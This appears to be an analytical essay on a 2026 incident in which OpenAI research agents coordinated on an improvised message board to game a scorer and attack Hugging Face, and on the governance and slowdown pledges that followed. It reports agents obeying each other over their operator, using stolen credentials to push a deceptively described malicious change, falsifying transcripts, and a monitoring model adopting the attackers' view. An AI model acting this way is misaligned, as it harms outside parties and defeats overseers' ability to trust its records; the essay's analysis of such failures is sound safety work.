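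The group could also learn things that no single agent could. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never finds out how the scoring works. But through the board, an agent could arrange for information about its own scoring to reach the others after its run ended.

Contact with each other sometimes restrained the agents. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agents treated the board as the authority on what was allowed, when they should have been following OpenAI's instructions.

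### Would a test of one agent have predicted this?

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving copies of the same model the same tasks, providing a board to only some of them, and counting how many in each group attack outsiders. Neither report includes this experiment, and METR could not have run it because OpenAI had shut down the research model.

OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and software from its products reduced the rate more than 100-fold. This favours the first explanation, because the change affects how each agent behaves, not how many there are. But OpenAI doesn't mention whether the agents in these tests could contact one another. An agent that follows its instructions when alone might stop following them after reading a thousand messages from agents that ignore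 theirs.

Even an accurate test of one agent can badly underestimate what a group will do. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems and using it. If they work alone, we should expect about

1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2

attackers. The chance that at least one agent finds a way in is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If that agent tells the others and 90% of them join in, the expected number of attackers becomes roughly

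0.70 × 0.90 × 1,200 ≈ 756.

The test would have accurately measured how often an agent finds a way in, but not what an agent does when another agent offers it one. Developers could test that with a single agent and a fake message board, but they would have to guess what the other agents might write, and the real agents kept inventing new ways to organise themselves for days. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and now plans more training and testing with several agents, partly so that they resist messages from unverified sources.

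The two explanations also overlap, because OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models carried this habit over to channels of their own. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A researcher told METR that the training in working with other agents might explain why agents acted on requests from the board.

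By Christiano's definition, an agent that did so was still misaligned, because its operator was OpenAI, not the other agents. An agent that was trying to do what OpenAI wanted would not have attacked Hugging Face, whoever suggested it. Better intent alignment would therefore very probably have prevented the attack, but only if the agents stayed aligned when other agents urged them to act against OpenAI's wishes. The assumption about copies still holds in a weaker form. A method that works on one AI can work on a thousand copies, but developers can't establish this by watching one copy on its own.

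### Using copies to check copies

In iterated amplification, the overseer gets help from copies of a model. METR's investigators did something similar. They could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another Sol agent to review the case, and it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no specific sign that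 Sol was lying, but could not rule it out.

This is the problem of shared errors, which voting among copies can't remove. The evidence comes from only one model in one investigation, and METR found that different prompts improved the results somewhat. But an overseer who asks copies of a model to check other copies may get back the same bad judgement she was trying to catch.

The agents also worked together to falsify their transcripts. METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs. Whether they differed matters to any overseer who judges agents by their records.

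OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents reasoned openly about cheating and rarely tried to hide it from people. But an alert helps only if somebody understands it. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Even after the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not see how significant the messages were.

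METR's independence had limits. OpenAI agreed the questions with METR, set the dates and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment and stated that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training rewarded cheating comes from OpenAI alone. That evidence is some of the best support for the first explanation.

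### One owner

All the agents in the attack belonged to OpenAI, and most were trying to get past the same scorer. No agent lost anything when another passed, so an agent gave up very little by sharing a discovery, and METR noticed no free-riding. OpenAI's o1 usually kept its points in Li and Shirado's games, but players there had to give up points to contribute. Debate avoids the kind of cooperation seen in the attack by letting one system gain only when the other loses.

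Agents working for rival companies would often have a reason to expose or sabotage one another. The conflicts among OpenAI's agents on their message board were mostly about coordination, as when one agent overwrote another's work or posted under the wrong name. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. If agents from two companies found the same board, they might compete as their owners do, or they might help each other against both owners. The attack on Hugging Face gives little indication of which is more likely.

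## The division of labour with governance, and the attempts of 2026 to slow AI

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and by the end of November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing limits on how quickly companies build more capable AI. People who study one overseer with one AI have usually left such limits to governance. Whether that makes sense depends on how much their research leaves for governance to do, and on whether governments and companies can do it.

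### What a good technical solution leaves to governance

Christiano took up this question in the mid-2010s in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He thought any solution would need both technical and social progress, but that strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. If people can build AI that is both efficient and safe, they have dealt with the most serious concerns, however badly society coordinates. People may have to stop one another from using the most efficient AI if it is unsafe.

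He gave rough measures of efficiency and safety. A system that costs twice as much as the cheapest one that can do the same task is 50% efficient. A system's safety is the fraction of its output that its user can expect to keep, with the rest going to ends the user didn't choose.

By these measures, a good technical solution is safe AI that is about 90% efficient. Christiano thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems but probably couldn't handle a tenfold gap. Researchers would therefore do more good by raising the efficiency of safe AI from 10% to 90% than from 1% to 10%, and they wouldn't have to reach 100%.

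A small efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI takes little organisation to offset. Engineers tend to prefer projects that they think help people, which makes unsafe projects slightly harder to staff. If the gap is modest, regulation in the most productive countries might be enough without a treaty. Christiano compared blocking much more efficient unsafe systems worldwide to nuclear disarmament, and said he would be surprised if governments managed it.

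He estimated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether one starts from average economic growth or from typical returns on capital. We can apply the same growth rates to smaller productivity gaps, assuming that 0.1% of the world's resources goes into unsafe AI and nobody intervenes.

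Now suppose that regulators do intervene, by confiscating everything an unsafe system produces whenever they catch one. Its owners care only about how much they expect to keep. If safe AI has efficiency e, it gives them e for certain, while unsafe AI gives them 1 if they escape and nothing if they don't. Regulators must therefore catch at least a fraction

p = 1 − e

of unsafe systems to make safe AI the better choice.

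| Efficiency of safe AI | Unsafe systems that regulators must catch | Unsafe share of resources after ten years without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.104% to 0.109% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.15% to 0.22% |
| 10% | 90% | 3% to 50% |

If safe AI is 90% as efficient as unsafe AI, regulators can miss most offenders and still deter them, and ten years of inaction does little harm. If it is only 10% as efficient, regulators have to catch nearly everyone, and quickly. Heavier penalties would let them catch fewer offenders, but regulators would still have to do more if the efficiency gap were larger.

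This is good support for the claim that technical progress reduces the work governance has to do, but it gives no reason to expect that governance will do the rest. Christiano was sceptical of most of the social solutions he listed, and was surprised by how often he met people who trusted such solutions so much that they saw no need for a very good technical one. He told AXRP in 2021 that social arrangements could still thwart a workforce of misaligned machines, but that people would be in "a really bad position" by then.

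Regulators also have to recognise an unsafe system. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists the ability to track and forecast how risky a given development is as a separate factor from progress on safety and the ability to restrain AI development. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.

### Costs that fall on other people

David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, doubts that alignment would help as much as Christiano's essay suggests. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) describes protection from extinction as a common good, which companies have too little incentive to provide. His example is a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everybody.

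With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, that comes to $80 billion, or 80 times what the developer earns. But the developer's own life accounts for only $10 of that, so a purely selfish developer would go ahead.

If researchers improved alignment enough to cut the risk to one in 100 million, the expected loss would fall to $800 million, which is less than the profit. Krueger thinks, however, that partial progress can make matters worse, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes enormous.

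Christiano's measures show how improving an unsafe AI could give regulators more to do. Suppose the safe option is an AI that a person checks at every step, which makes it 50% efficient. No one will buy a fully efficient AI that leaves its user only 40% of the output. If researchers improve it until the user keeps 60%, people will switch to it, and the other 40% of its output will go to ends they didn't choose. Regulators had nothing to do before the improvement, but now they must catch more than one in six of these systems to make the safe option better for users.

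So technical progress doesn't always reduce the work left to governance. It does once the user keeps nearly everything, but researchers may first have to pass through a stage where it doesn't. Krueger also dislikes the term "alignment tax", because it suggests that accepting the tax guarantees an aligned system. Some of the extra work is finding out whether the system is safe. A team may need weeks to discuss the results, while an AI that improves itself without waiting for people could take its next step in milliseconds.

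In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit raise an objection much like Wei Dai's, about whose goals count. They distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. They read Christiano's definition of intent alignment as direct alignment.

They give the example of Mark, who builds a system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If he is dismayed because he never wanted this, direct alignment has failed, and a better training method could help him. If he carries on after finding out, the system is doing what he wants and only social alignment has failed. He then has no use for a better training method, and other people would have to stop him.

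Korinek and Balwit also show where research on one operator would remain useful. If society had a complete set of preferences and ran the AI itself, social alignment would be the same problem as direct alignment. Societies don't have such preferences, and larger groups usually agree on less. But people agree on many important choices, such as saving lives, and AI can follow those. Governance has to settle the rest, or decide to leave people free to choose.

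In Christiano's essay, a safe system is one that does what its users want. His claim that safe and efficient AI would address the most serious concerns is therefore true only if those concerns are about losing control to machines. Governance would still have to deal with operators like the second Mark, however low the alignment tax became.

### Pauses and pledges

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

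Later promises also depended on what rivals did. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner." Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes Anthropic's first slowdown pledge in similar terms and says Anthropic will never have to keep it, because some rival will always refuse.

The main attempts after that differed in what they cost and in how far rivals followed:

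| Measure | Who bore the cost | Did rivals match it? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | OpenAI | In part: Anthropic paused some riskier training | No |
| Outside evaluators inside companies, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI followed Anthropic | No |
| White House accord, September | Companies that comply | Six companies signed | No |
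| US–China talks, September | Neither side, to any great extent | Both governments took part | No limit to enforce |
| Anthropic's training delay and waiting period, November | Anthropic | OpenAI published a proposal of its own | No |

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and covered the training of models meant for deployment. OpenAI paused training again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

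On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-wrote both 2018 papers on amplification and debate, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), whose title echoes the July public letter *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

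Promises that depend on what rivals do need evaluators, because somebody has to check whether the rivals have slowed down. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious weakness, because the secrets a company most wants to keep from its rivals may include the methods that evaluators need to see.

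President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. A few days before the accord, the United States and China had announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Those announcements were the closest thing in 2026 to the bargaining between governments that Carl Shulman expected. The channel may help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, but it doesn't slow either country's research.

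On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety work and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Anthropic continued to run smaller experiments.

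Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with a similar rule for everyone, along with risk assessments, testing, evaluators and powers to slow development. The compulsory wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

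OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The longer Chinese version of the UA.News article describes a series of levels. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks at the next one, starting with evidence that people could see and understand what the model was doing. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The proposal included no role for governments and no penalty for breaking the limit.

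### What the delays bought

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would slow AI. He estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

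A 14-day wait delays progress more if a company repeats it for every new model. Lifland estimates that repeated waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He estimates that the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the compulsory wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

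We can roughly compare the waiting periods with the gaps in Christiano's essay. If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait leaves its capability researchers without their best model about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait about 75% of the time. These figures exaggerate the loss, because the researchers can still use the previous model. But the short wait looks similar to the 10% gap that Christiano thought society could probably handle, and the long one looks much more demanding. Amodei drew a similar line, adopting the short wait voluntarily and asking for a law to impose the long one.

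It is hard to measure what companies give up by delaying. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The November delay is harder to assess because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic released new models on 9 November as usual.

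The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Even the company's critic at Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. The company's shares nevertheless rose 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to UA.News, though an index provider was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy.

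Slowing down may save the companies money. The UA.News article cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that each more capable model costs far more than the last and that investors would welcome a break from the race. Suppliers such as Nvidia, which sells the chips, would then bear some of the cost of a slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

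Amodei's case for slowing down also complicates the idea that technical and social progress can replace each other. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models have enough in common with dangerous ones to be worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down does very little good unless researchers use the time to make technical progress.

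### Alignment, competition or politics?

Unsolved technical problems led to the pauses. OpenAI stopped training in September because one of its models did not respect its limits. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Reliable intent alignment would have prevented the attack and made AI that builds AI much less frightening. This fits Christiano's claim that better technical solutions leave less for governance to do.

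It also helps explain why the pauses were short. Christiano's essay mostly considers people who can switch to safe AI that is somewhat less efficient. A company that pauses has nothing to switch to, and gives up the whole benefit of the new model while it waits.

Christiano's position has changed with the evidence. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, and thinks people should probably slow down now. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has a better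 than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

This is what his old essay would recommend when the technical solution is weak. But governance also turned out to need technical work that has little to do with alignment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that a company could build a very powerful system, delay its release for safety reasons, and then have it stolen. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research. Aligning a model doesn't prevent someone from copying it and retraining the copy.

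Competition limited what companies would do alone. Anthropic said so explicitly in its February revision, and Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there are also risks in not using AI while other companies and countries do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

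But competition also spread one of the measures. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a race to the top. It works best for practices that attract staff or customers and require little sacrifice. The evaluators spread between companies within hours, but the pauses that required the most sacrifice did not.

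Competition law added another obstacle. If rivals agree to produce less, a court may treat them as a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages safety cooperation even where the legal risk is only perceived. In Critch's story about the Production Web, antitrust law was a possible reason why boards that all wanted to slow down never agreed to do so, and companies ran into this problem in 2026.

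A government could remove that obstacle by passing a law, so by the end of the year the main constraint was political. The heads of the leading companies had publicly asked for restraint, but the President was sceptical of slowing down and the accord he signed had no force. In September, Huamani and Chan had warned in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it.

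Distrust of the companies made a law harder to pass. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. In October a draft bill it was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and relies on another in practice. If companies can do this under existing rules, a stricter law will need inspectors who can check which framework a company actually follows.

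Legislation is also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. By December, calls for new restrictions were growing and the balance of power in Washington was about to change, so a law might still pass. Until then, companies could drop nearly all the measures in the table whenever they liked.

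An American law would not bind China, and Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead is short, but he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would last. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. Both accept that a long slowdown needs China's agreement, but they disagree about whether a short one, combined with good engineering, would be enough.

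### The part that AI advice played

AI played only a small documented part in these decisions. Two reasons persuaded Amodei, and neither was a warning from an AI. OpenAI stopped training in September because of what a model had done. Huamani and Chan link the agreement among company leaders to a warning from a former researcher.

AI helped people understand the attack on Hugging Face. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts for its report, and Amodei, the head of a rival company, cited that report when he described the attacking agents as a fanatically devoted collective. Sol's reading therefore contributed, through human investigators, to Amodei's case for slowing down. But Sol readily accepted the attackers' point of view, and an adviser with the same tendency could have told a company's board that there was less to worry about.
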